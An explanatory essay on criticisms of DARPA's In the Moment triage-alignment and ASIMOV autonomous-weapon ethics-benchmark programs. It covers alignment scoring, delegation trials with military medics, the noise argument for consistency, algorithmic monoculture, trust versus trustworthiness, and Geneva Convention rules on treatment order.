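# Criticisms of delegating morally loaded military decisions to algorithms

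## What DARPA's triage and ethics-benchmark programs do

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Defense Department, and two of its programs concern moral judgment in war. In the Moment (ITM), announced in March 2022, develops software for triage, which means deciding whom to treat or evacuate first when medics cannot help everyone at once. The software is meant to choose as a particular trusted person would. Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) followed in January 2024 and develops tests that score how ethically an autonomous weapon behaves. The objections to delegating such judgments to algorithms are partly philosophical, but the strength of each depends on what the two programs build and measure.

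### A case without an agreed answer

Suppose a gunman attacks a checkpoint and wounds a soldier, and a guard shoots the gunman. The gunman is losing blood fast, while the soldier's wound is serious but less urgent. The only medic within reach can start on just one of them. A medic who goes by the severity of the wounds would start with the gunman. Another would say that the gunman brought this about, so the soldier should not have to wait for him.

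Military medics in Britain faced a question of this kind in a 2025 trial of ITM's methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news story from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), lists the choice between attacker and victim among the factors in triage decisions that have no "correct" answer. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the program's call for proposals, describes such situations as "difficult domains", where trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values complicate the decision.

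The checkpoint case has no answer key, which is a technical problem as well as a moral one, because engineers normally test an AI system against a key and report its error rate. ITM instead measures how closely a system's decisions resemble people's. The idea comes from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ. As DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains, researchers in that field compare the edge an algorithm draws with the range of edges experts draw. If the algorithm stays within that range over many trials, they call it comparable to human performance.

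### How In the Moment works

Researchers first measure people's decision-maker attributes, which are tendencies in how a person decides, such as favouring members of their own unit. They put each person through short scenarios with forced-choice questions, which DARPA calls probes. In its call for proposals, DARPA allowed no more than some hundreds of questions per domain and expected a reference group of perhaps three to five trusted experts, who did not have to agree with one another. Researchers then represent each person's answers as a position in a space with one axis per attribute. A medic who picks the soldier at the checkpoint, and keeps picking the less blameworthy patient as the details change, scores high on the axis for moral responsibility.

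Which axes to use has shifted over the years. *ALIGN*, a 2025 paper on steering language models, lists six from an earlier triage dataset: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. The program's evaluation team has since tested four others, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define roughly as follows:

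- **Merit focus:** how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone ranks patients by their closeness to the decision-maker's own military unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when danger threatens during triage.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

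A high score on any of these attributes is neither good nor bad in itself. Merit focus determines the choice in the checkpoint case, and affiliation focus would lead to the same choice if the soldier belonged to the medic's unit. The British trial kept these two attributes and added potential quality of life and quantity of life. DARPA has not treated the choice of attributes as settled. DARPA (2025) wrote, "We need to understand what to align to," when answering questions about a small-business research call in support of ITM.

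The algorithmic decision-maker is the software that chooses among courses of action. Several contractors built versions around language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, a June 2024 paper, reported early tests of how often small open models, set to high or low values of an attribute, gave answers that followed the setting.

 

The contractor Kitware later gave the language model a narrower job, which the company describes in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The model only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple distance calculation then selects the option whose ratings lie closest to the target person's profile. In an invented example on a scale from 0 to 1, the model rates "treat the soldier first" at 0.8 for merit focus and "treat the attacker first" at 0.1. For a medic whose own merit focus is 0.9,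 the distances are 0.1 and 0.8, so the software selects the soldier. For a medic at 0.2, the same ratings give distances of 0.6 and 0.1, so it selects the attacker.

*ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates the same reversal, but with the setting placed in the model's instructions instead. In its example, a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The baseline model, which has no attribute to match, treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. With moral desert set high, the model treats the other person first and gives that person's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

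An alignment score then expresses how closely the software matches the reference group or person, notionally from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment). Researchers give the algorithm the same probes as the humans and compare the attributes its answers reveal with theirs. When the reference is a group of trusted experts, an algorithm scores high if it is close to many of them and low if it is at the fringe. When the reference is a single medic who strongly favours their own unit, the software therefore scores high by favouring that unit too.

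The last step tests delegation, which means letting another person or a machine decide for you. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines the trust the program studies as the willingness to delegate difficult decisions. In the original design, triage professionals read the decisions of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human expert without knowing who made them, then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. DARPA wanted them to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second (another passage in the call for proposals says 80%).

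McVay and colleagues ran a version of this with 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Participants first answered the attribute questions. They then saw decisions from software set to profiles near to and far from their own, along with the baseline, and gave trust ratings and delegation choices. They picked the aligned software over the baseline in 85% of the choices. In the British trial, at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025, medics worked through desktop and virtual-reality scenarios and then reviewed the answers of a supposed lead medic. They learned only after the exercise that the answers came from an AI, so they made their choices believing they were judging a medic.

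### From small-unit triage to cybersecurity

DARPA planned ITM to run for three and a half years, with 24 months on triage in small units far from a hospital and then 18 months on mass-casualty events. The first phase would match software to a group of experts and the second to a single individual. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names the contractors. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure the human attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy, with advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications. Kitware (2023) put its own share at $11.5 million.

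According to Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity, where a defender has to trade off the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (January 2026) describes the phase as still under way. The phase was planned to last eighteen months, which would put its end in October 2026, but that date is not confirmed.

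The call for proposals also describes two uses, which are meant to illustrate long-term need, not products for the contractors to build. In one, soldiers with little medical training get triage decisions modelled on those of a group of experts. In the other, a combat hospital runs software tuned to its commander, such as a colonel trained as a trauma surgeon. DARPA adds that the commander would likely be responsible for the decisions made in the hospital, including those made by an autonomous system.

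### In, on and off the loop

How much such a commander would have left to do depends on the human's role in the system. With a human in the loop, the software recommends treating the attacker first, and nothing happens until a person approves. With a human on the loop, treatment goes ahead in the order the software chose unless someone steps in. With a human off the loop, nobody takes part in the decision.

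In its 2022 call for ITM, DARPA asked for algorithms that could take on "human-off-the-loop" responsibilities and ruled out approaches that need a human in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions. When DARPA named the contractors in 2023, however, Matt Turek, then the program's manager, expected it to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that humans could override. Kitware's January 2026 article says its software "supports human judgment rather than overriding it", but the company's other account describes the second phase as "enabling human-off-the-loop delegation". The worry that medics will defer too readily to a machine applies only if medics still make the decisions, while the worry that no one will be responsible is strongest when they don't.

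The usual reference point for weapons is a directive that the Pentagon updated in 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes the directive's test for an autonomous weapon system, which is whether the system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Under that wording, a weapon can count as autonomous even while an operator watches it and could stop it, because the test concerns what the system can do alone.

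### How ASIMOV scores a weapon

ASIMOV builds the test for weapons of this kind. It does not build the weapons, and DARPA (2024) stressed when it announced the contracts that the program does not write the algorithms that control them either. T. J. Klausutis, the program manager, said in the same announcement, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible".

The yardstick is a set of five principles that the Defense Department adopted for its own use of AI. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, a DARPA-funded paper on such a benchmark, set them out in terms close to these:

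- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- **Equitable:** organizations take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods, data and design documents.
- **Reliable:** the system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
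- **Governable:** the system does its job while it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or switch it off if it misbehaves.

A simulator cannot directly measure whether a system is "responsible", so the contractors break each principle down. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the call for proposals, divides principles into key attributes, then into values, actions and behaviours, and finally into observables, which a test can record. Examples include how close people stand to a target, whether the target is on a no-strike list, the estimated collateral damage and the system's ability to disengage.

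The ASIMOV test, which does not involve triage, measures how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well a given system performs in it. Suppose that, a few minutes earlier in the checkpoint example, an armed drone overhead has to decide whether to fire on the gunman. The scenario is easy on a clear day with nobody near him. It gets harder as bystanders crowd in, communications degrade, the rules of engagement change or the gunman passes himself off as a civilian. DARPA proposes to report performance as an Autonomy Readiness Level (ARL), a graded score for each principle, with labels such as "Responsible ARL5" or "Equitable ARL8". The ARL is modeled on the Technology Readiness Level, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is.

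ASIMOV's plan covers 24 months. In the first year, contractors build a benchmark and test it in simulated scenes. In the second, they refine it, possibly with field data, and DARPA judges the benchmarks by their coverage, repeatability and compactness. An ELSI group advises throughout. Seven organizations held contracts by December 2024: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The contractors' methods differ. CoVar, for example, promised a "mathematics of ethics" that represents scenarios and a commander's intent as graphs of linked facts, according to Space Daily.

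If the contracts started around the time of the announcement, two years would take the program to about the end of 2026. DARPA's undated program page, *ASIMOV*, gives no phase or end date. The most recent such work is the REBAR paper of May 2026, from the University of Pennsylvania, Kitware, Duality Robotics and others. It acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses the same five principles and readiness levels. Diller and colleagues split the principles into 135 observables and tested a simulated drone in scenarios drawn from 215 configurations. The drone had to find and report military equipment. It recognized objects well and usually completed its mission, but it was bad at refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy scenarios. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

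### The objections

Defenders of such algorithms say that they only support human judgment and can make it more consistent. Critics of ITM's central idea answer that software doesn't deserve a medic's trust just because it shares her preferences, since those preferences may be wrong. Critics also worry about automation bias, in which a medic under pressure may rely on the software's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for herself. If the software prioritizes the attacker and the soldier dies, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to answer for the death but nobody can fairly be blamed. Medics and commanders may also suffer moral deskilling, losing the ability to make such choices well because they no longer make them. Critics of ASIMOV argue that a readiness score may be precise without measuring ethical conduct. Programs like these also face the charge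 of ethics-washing, which means using the language and institutions of ethics to win legitimacy for military AI without accepting any constraint on it.

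## The claim that algorithms make moral decisions more consistent

Suppose the checkpoint attack happens twice, at two posts, with the same wounds and the same history. The medic at one post treats the soldier first, and the medic at the other treats the gunman first. The two gunmen's chances of living then differ only because different medics were on duty. Defenders of delegation start from cases like this. People judge like cases differently, and one person may judge the same case differently after twenty hours without sleep, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same facts.

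The terms used in this argument come from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variation in professional judgment. Level noise is a difference in people's averages, as when one medic rates every casualty a point more urgent than her colleagues do. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular kinds of case. A medic might rate burns higher than his colleagues do and head wounds lower, while his average matches theirs. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a medic rates a casualty 7 in the morning but would have rated him 5 at the end of a night shift.

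Doctors disagree with one another. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, had three physicians read each of several hundred patient descriptions and judge whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Individual answers matched the majority 90.5% of the time. If the majority came from those same three answers, as the number of answers collected suggests, one of the three dissented on more than a quarter of the questions. Morally difficult cases divide doctors further. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 US-based physicians, and on 24 of the dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Neither study tested battlefield triage, however, and no physician answered the same case twice, so the figures can't separate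 fatigue from settled differences of opinion.

### How noise adds to error

Where a right answer exists, inconsistency also makes judgments less accurate, and a standard identity in statistics gives the amount:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which is roughly their typical distance from that average. Each error is the bias plus a deviation d, so its square is bias² + 2 × bias × d + d². Over many judgments, the deviations average out to zero, so the middle term vanishes, and the average of d² is noise². The mean squared error is therefore bias² + noise², so reducing noise lowers it by the same amount whatever the bias is. Researchers can also measure noise without knowing the right answer, by comparing judgments of the same case.

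Suppose casualties who are bleeding internally with few outward signs have a true urgency of 8 on a 10-point scale. Medics rate them 7 on average, with a noise of 2, while an algorithm rates them 6 on average, with a noise of 0.5.

| | Bias (points too low) | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medics | 1 | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Algorithm | 2 | 0.5 | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 |

The algorithm errs less overall, but it underrates the same kind of casualty every time. Suppose the evacuation helicopter takes everyone rated 7 or higher. If the ratings follow a bell curve, half of the medics' ratings for these casualties would meet the cut-off, but only about 2% of the algorithm's would. The medics make larger mistakes, including an occasional rating of 3, but the algorithm leaves nearly all of these people behind. Mean squared error doesn't reflect this because it ignores the cut-off.

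A defender can answer that a consistent bias is the easiest fault to correct. Once surgeons' findings show that the algorithm rates hidden bleeding 2 points too low, its developers can add 2 points and reduce the error to 0.25. Adding a point to every medic's rating would still leave an error of 4. This is a good answer where later findings show how urgent the case was.

### Cases without a right answer

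No later finding will settle the checkpoint case, because the two medics agree about the wounds and disagree about whether guilt should count. Bias is the distance from the right answer, so without a right answer, neither bias nor total error is defined. Researchers can measure only the disagreement. Software would have no noise if it always treated the soldier first, always treated the gunman first, or always treated the taller man first, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over another.

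The consistency argument holds for occasion noise, the variation in one person's decisions from one occasion to another. A medic who would treat the gunman when rested and the soldier when exhausted is not expressing a moral view by switching, so removing that variation loses nothing she would defend. Differences that persist between medics, however, may reflect considered moral views. Chandak and colleagues point out that under a framework widely used in medicine, doctors should respect the patient's wishes, act in the patient's interest, avoid harm and be just, and that the framework deliberately leaves those four values unranked. Two doctors who rank them differently can both be practising good medicine. Calling their difference noise assumes that it is undesirable, and that assumption needs an argument about fairness, since accuracy is no longer at stake. One such argument is that the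 gunman's treatment shouldn't depend on which medic is on duty.

### One standard or many

Matching software to one medic, as In the Moment aims to do, removes her occasion noise but preserves her standing differences from other medics. In the urgency example, the medics' squared noise is 4. Suppose 1 of this comes from occasion noise and 3 from standing differences. If every medic gets software that perfectly copies her own settled judgment, the error across the force falls from 5 to 4, and most of the inconsistency remains.

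Two medics at separate checkpoints, with opposite views on how merit should affect treatment order, might each waver on a given day. Software tuned to each medic's views applies those views the same way every time, so the two checkpoints now disagree every time. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), by Kitware researchers, describes a method in which a language model can score the options once for all attributes, and the same scores can be used for any target profile. Whoever chooses the target profile therefore decides who gets treated first.

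A force that wants the same treatment at every post has to choose a single standard. It could use one trusted medic's profile, but her biases would then apply everywhere. If she underrates hidden bleeding by 3 points, the mean squared error is at least 9 at every post. The force could instead match the software to a group of experts, but the alignment score would then favour the most common view among them. It could also write down a rule, such as the principle that medical need alone decides. A written rule needs no AI, and Kahneman and his co-authors recommend guidelines and structured procedures as well as algorithms. The case for software depends on whether it applies the chosen standard more consistently than trained people with a checklist.

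### How steady language models are

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second run. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) used voting to make answers to 62 triage scenarios more consistent. Researchers asked each question ten times, telling the model to show a high level of an attribute in five runs and a low level in the other five. Answers given under the instruction opposite to the target level counted as votes against. With Llama 2 13B, a small open model, voting raised the share of answers that matched the target level from 79.6% to 83% for high targets and from 76.1% to 86.4% for low ones.

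A year later, *ALIGN* removed the randomness by fixing the random seed and having the model always choose the most probable next word. Identical text then produces an identical answer, so any error recurs on every rerun. Four open models followed the target setting in 66% to 75% of cases on average, compared with 50% for a model that ignored it. The samples are also small. A specialized model called Kaleido scored 100% on protocol focus, but the 2024 dataset has only three scenarios for that attribute.

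Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, a project with In the Moment funding, found frequent errors in the original scenarios, corrected them and expanded the set to 200. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a plain instruction, followed high settings 88% of the time but low settings only 22%. With no setting, it picked the high option in 85.5% of cases, so the instruction to go low made little difference to its choices. The term "bias" is meaningful here because the target profile supplies the right answer. Software built this way for a medic with low scores would lean towards the model's default choices rather than hers.

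Chen and colleagues reduced this bias by breaking the decision into steps. The model lists the options and relevant facts, weights the facts, discards minor ones and adds up a score for each option. With this method, GPT-4o followed high settings 90.5% of the time and low settings 68%. Human reviewers found the weighting and discarding of facts to be the least accurate part. In one case, the model scored one option 1.26 and the other 1.17, then recommended the lower-scoring option. Kitware's distance calculation prevents that error, but the ratings it uses can still be wrong.

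More recent models consistently give the same answer when a question is repeated, even with the randomness left on. Chandak and colleagues asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, each of their 50 dilemmas ten times. They measured the spread of the answers as entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.855 for the physician panel. The models' answers hardly varied more on the cases that divided the physicians most. Their written explanations usually covered considerations on both sides before reaching the same choice.

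This is the best evidence for the noise argument, but it concerns one model at a time. The researchers found no significant difference between the variation among the models and the variation among the physicians. GPT 5.2 and three other models gave patient autonomy an estimated 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the pooled physicians. A hospital that changed supplier could change its moral priorities without noticing. An update might have the same effect, because Chandak and colleagues treat each profile as specific to one version of a model, and developers have since released newer ones.

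A model that gives consistent answers to identical text may still give different answers about the same casualty, because no two medics would describe him in the same words. In tests of three frontier models, Chandak and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of choices on average, compared with 3% when they reran the original text. Reversing the moral content changed 23%, so the models responded more to substance than to phrasing.

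Gourabathina and colleagues found a larger effect of wording in five older models. They had GPT-4o rewrite patient descriptions in a more emotional or more hesitant tone, or with the patient's gender switched or removed, while trying to keep the medical content the same. On the original text, GPT-4o matched the physician majority on 91.7% of questions, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Its score fell by 10 points when the tone was more emotional. To check that the rewriting had not changed the medical content, the researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In those cases, the models' scores fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. This comparison favours the physicians because it excludes cases where their majority answer changed. The models' losses are less likely to be due to chance,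 since each model answered three times and the researchers used its majority answer.

One study measured lost accuracy and the other measured changed choices, so they don't yield a single figure for sensitivity to wording, but both suggest a weakness in the argument for delegation. If an exhausted medic dictates the description, her clipped or agitated phrasing becomes part of the input and brings back some of the occasion noise the software was supposed to remove. Software that worked from sensor readings would avoid some of this.

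### When every post makes the same mistake

If developers solve these problems and the software becomes perfectly consistent, it will also repeat its mistakes consistently. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm is not normally a moral concern in itself, but becomes one when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, make decisions in many places, because a person they misjudge can then lose out in all of them. If a medic in the field underrates a casualty's hidden bleeding, the casualty gets another chance when hospital staff examine him. If the medic and the hospital rely on the same software, it will underrate his injury both times.

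Independent judgments also carry more information than repeated ones. If two medics' deviations are independent, averaging their ratings of the hidden bleeding reduces the squared noise from 4 to 2 and the total error from 5 to 3, well below the algorithm's 4.25. Running the algorithm a second time barely reduces its error, because nearly all of that error is bias.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove a related result about hiring. Two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each can use its own ranking or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same flawed list, whereas if both rank for themselves, it takes the best remaining candidate on a separate list, which may correct a mistake in the first firm's. Under fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm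 that is more accurate than the firms' own rankings and that each firm does better to use whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The result does not hold if the algorithm is accurate enough. Two medics treating a crowd of casualties from one list are in a similar position, although, unlike the firms, they can talk to each other.

Tuning the software to individual medics doesn't guarantee independent decisions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) recounts earlier research that found decisions can converge even when systems share only some components. In Kitware's method, the versions for different medics can all draw on the same ratings from a language model. If the model confuses who shot whom, every version that uses those ratings will treat the wrong man as blameless, even if the versions still reflect the medics' disagreements about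 merit.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter also a co-author of the 2021 hiring result, conclude that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. They reply to the worry about exclusion by arguing that the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. The same applies to triage, since a helicopter with four seats carries four casualties whoever ranks them. But if a shared algorithm ranks people with hidden bleeding too low, they miss a seat every time. Hedden and Raghavan answer that, if nothing is known about an algorithm's biases, any given group is as likely to lose out under many algorithms as under one. They accept that this answer depends on what is known, and the tests of GPT-4o show that a triage model can have a known bias.

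Hedden and Raghavan also consider the idea that fairness requires giving everyone some chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should get equal chances of it. On that view, differences among medics act as a crude lottery, which a fixed rule abolishes. Hedden and Raghavan respond that job candidates have unequal claims because they differ in merit. This response is weaker at the checkpoint, where the medics disagree about whether merit should count.

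Hedden and Raghavan's point that human errors are also correlated applies better to triage. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Medics who took the same course may all miss the same signs of bleeding, in which case a second medic helps less than the calculation above suggests. Developers can also build variety into a single system by averaging many rankings. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that used one averaged ranking made the best hires, followed closely by firms that ranked independently and less closely by firms that shared an ordinary algorithm. Averaging rankings for triage would require several models that make different errors, or ratings from many medics, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that such pooling may be impractical.

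Competition is another safeguard in hiring, because a firm that finds better information can drop the common ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the losses from monoculture in one such market and concludes that it does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. A medic ordered to use the issued system cannot drop its ranking, even with better information.

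The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. If software always puts casualties of one kind last, few of them get early treatment, and nobody discovers whether it would have saved them. Medics who disagree about priorities would treat some of them early and find out. Hedden and Raghavan study a simple model in which everyone picks the option that has looked best so far. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that each learn only from their own experience identify the better of two options more often than one group that pools its experience. A website could fix this problem with a little deliberate experimenting, but doing the same with casualties would need its own justification. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

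Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm's biases may be easier to detect, because outcomes trace back to one ranking. This is an advantage in the case of hidden bleeding, because hospital records could expose the 2-point error and one correction would reach every post. At the checkpoint, however, the records would show only that every post made the same choice, and anyone who objected would have to persuade whoever set the target profile to change it.

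## Agreement with the user as a reason to delegate

In the second phase of DARPA's In the Moment program, the person who will rely on the triage software chooses the profile it follows, on the theory that she will let it decide if it decides as she would. Because cases like the checkpoint have no established right answer, DARPA proposed in its 2022 call that trust should rest on how well the software reflects the attributes of trusted humans. The program's researchers have since found that people trust software more, and delegate to it more readily, when its priorities match their own. Even if that finding is true, it may be a poor reason to delegate.

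### The evaluation with 64 military medical staff

McVay and colleagues had participants judge software set to profiles close to and far from their own, along with the baseline. One part of the study varied a single attribute (189 observations from 63 people) and the other varied several at once (256 observations from 64 people). The slides are undated, but the evaluation probably took place after the second phase began in April 2025, because Kitware describes work on several attributes at once as a task of that phase.

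Closer alignment was associated with higher trust in both parts, with correlations of .22 and .23. Alignment therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). The rest might reflect how trusting a medic is in general, or how competent the decisions looked to her.

The delegation results look much stronger. Participants chose the aligned software over the baseline 85% of the time, and each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of that preference by 2.75. A one-unit rise would, for example, increase a medic's chance of picking the aligned version from 50% to 73%.

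The two results are compatible, because a choice between two options shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. A medic who rates the aligned software 3 out of 5 and the baseline 2 will choose the aligned software, and so will one who rates them 5 and 1. If nearly all medics slightly prefer the same software, nearly all will choose it, even though their ratings of the two barely differ.

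The 85% matches DARPA's preliminary second-phase target for delegation. For trust, the preliminary targets were an intraclass correlation (a measure of how well two sets of scores agree) of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. The published trust figures are below both, though the comparison is rough because they appear to be ordinary correlations.

The meaning of the 85% figure also depends on the options medics had. McVay and colleagues call these "forced choice decisions" and mention no option of delegating to neither program, so a medic who trusted neither with a casualty would still have had to pick one. DARPA's original design included an experienced human's decisions for comparison, but McVay and colleagues list only the three kinds of software. The result therefore shows which of two programs medics preferred, but not whether they would hand decisions to either. Kitware nevertheless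 describes the DARPA program's target as raising "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60% to 85%, which is a much larger claim.

Forcing people to choose between advisers can hide their reluctance to use any of them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 adults in the US and UK the replies of three AI advisers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons behind it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants then considered new tasks and could turn down all three advisers. They did so in 12% of choices when the task was consultation, but in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. These were mild, hypothetical cases, so the 38% can't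 be assumed to apply to medics, but the result shows that people may refuse to delegate even to software built around their own values.

When the same participants chose whom to ask for advice, they most often (40%) chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. The In the Moment program's alignment score compares decisions, so if two medics both started with the soldier, one because the soldier was nearer and the other because she thought the gunman deserved to wait, the score would count them as agreeing on that question.

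### Earlier tests and the British trial

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in which alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute tested. The attributes were a preference for saving the most lives and a preference for patients likely to recover good functioning (quality of life). The 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. The team concluded that it had asked too few questions and that the scenarios were unclear, so it added injury-severity scores and tried again. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives, but the results for quality of life stayed weak.

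The researchers then recalculated the study's alignment scores with a new method, and the new scores predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, since it estimates a person's profile from how a larger group answered the same questions. But changing a measure after a disappointing result gives researchers a second chance to find a relationship by chance. The evaluation with 64 participants, which used different attributes, is sounder evidence.

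*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no triage training. Participants made a choice in one scenario, then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar one. When the decision-maker agreed with them, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Part of that effect may be circular, because the trust survey also asked participants whether the decision-maker's approach matched their own. In the larger of the two samples, 218 people recruited through Reddit, the correlation between agreement and trust was .15, which means agreement accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust.

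The pilot also tested explanations. One group could open an explanation with a button, another saw it automatically and a third got none. When participants disagreed with the software, those without explanations had 0.64 times the button group's odds of giving a higher trust rating, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. When participants agreed with the software, the ratio was about 0.90 (0.64 × 1.41). By these estimates, explanations helped more when participants disagreed with the software, although Smith and colleagues conclude that they helped most when participants already agreed. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the pilot provides little evidence about the effect of explanations.

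The British trial of October 2025 could provide an independent test, but Dstl gave no results when it described the trial in March 2026. In that trial, as in the tests by Cohn and colleagues, participants did not know that they were judging an AI. Hiding this usefully separates the effect of the decisions from people's feelings about machines, but a medic in the field would know. Smith and colleagues cite conflicting research on those feelings. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, while Candrian and Scherer (2022) found a preference for delegating to AI. A blind trial can't show which reaction would be more common among medics.

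### Trust and trustworthiness

Users can trust software that doesn't deserve it. DARPA's podcast page *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the program's aim as AI that "we're willing to trust" without being "foolish to do so". The delegation experiments measure only whether users are willing to trust the software, not whether it deserves that trust.

Cohn and colleagues go further and use the alignment score as their measure of trustworthiness. They calculate it by comparing the distribution of a medic's answers with that of the software's, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they differ more. The calculation includes neither patients' outcomes nor the rules of triage. Software that shares a medic's strong bias will therefore score as well aligned with her, and the program's evidence suggests that she will tend to trust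 it more.

If two medics examine a casualty separately and reach the same conclusion, each has some evidence that she is right, because they could have disagreed. Agreement from software tuned to a medic's own answers gives her no such evidence. It shows that the tuning worked, and the software would also have agreed with her if her priorities had been different.

Experience might correct misplaced trust where people can see the results. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Participants relied on the AI mainly according to how accurate they believed it was. They updated those beliefs in the right direction as they saw results, but only about half as fast as they should have under probability theory. Beliefs also carried over between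 tasks, so that a rating 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a rating 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

If medics behave similarly, a medic who has come to trust the software's priorities may start out trusting its assessment of hidden bleeding too, even though shared values are not evidence of medical accuracy. Hospital findings could eventually reveal errors in the bleeding assessment, but they couldn't show her whether guilt should count.

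DARPA's case rests on more than similarity. In its 2022 call, DARPA starts with people the military already trusts with critical decisions and assumes that the individual in the second phase resembles or belongs to that group. If an expert deserves trust and the software reproduces her judgment in new cases, the software deserves some of that trust too. The inference is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the expert's priorities are good and that a match on a few attributes extends to the rest of her judgment. Experiments in which participants judge software matched to themselves test neither assumption. A colonel may also have earned her reputation through surgical skill, which does not show whether she favours her own unit.

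### What the Geneva Convention allows

A more specific objection comes from the law of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick soldiers on both sides and allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions and similar criteria.

Suppose the checkpoint gunman is a soldier of an enemy state. He is losing blood faster, so the medic has to start with him, whatever she thinks of the attack. People disagree morally about choosing between attacker and victim, but in this case the law supplies an answer. (If the gunman belongs to no armed force, Article 12 may not cover him, and his protection would depend on other rules.)

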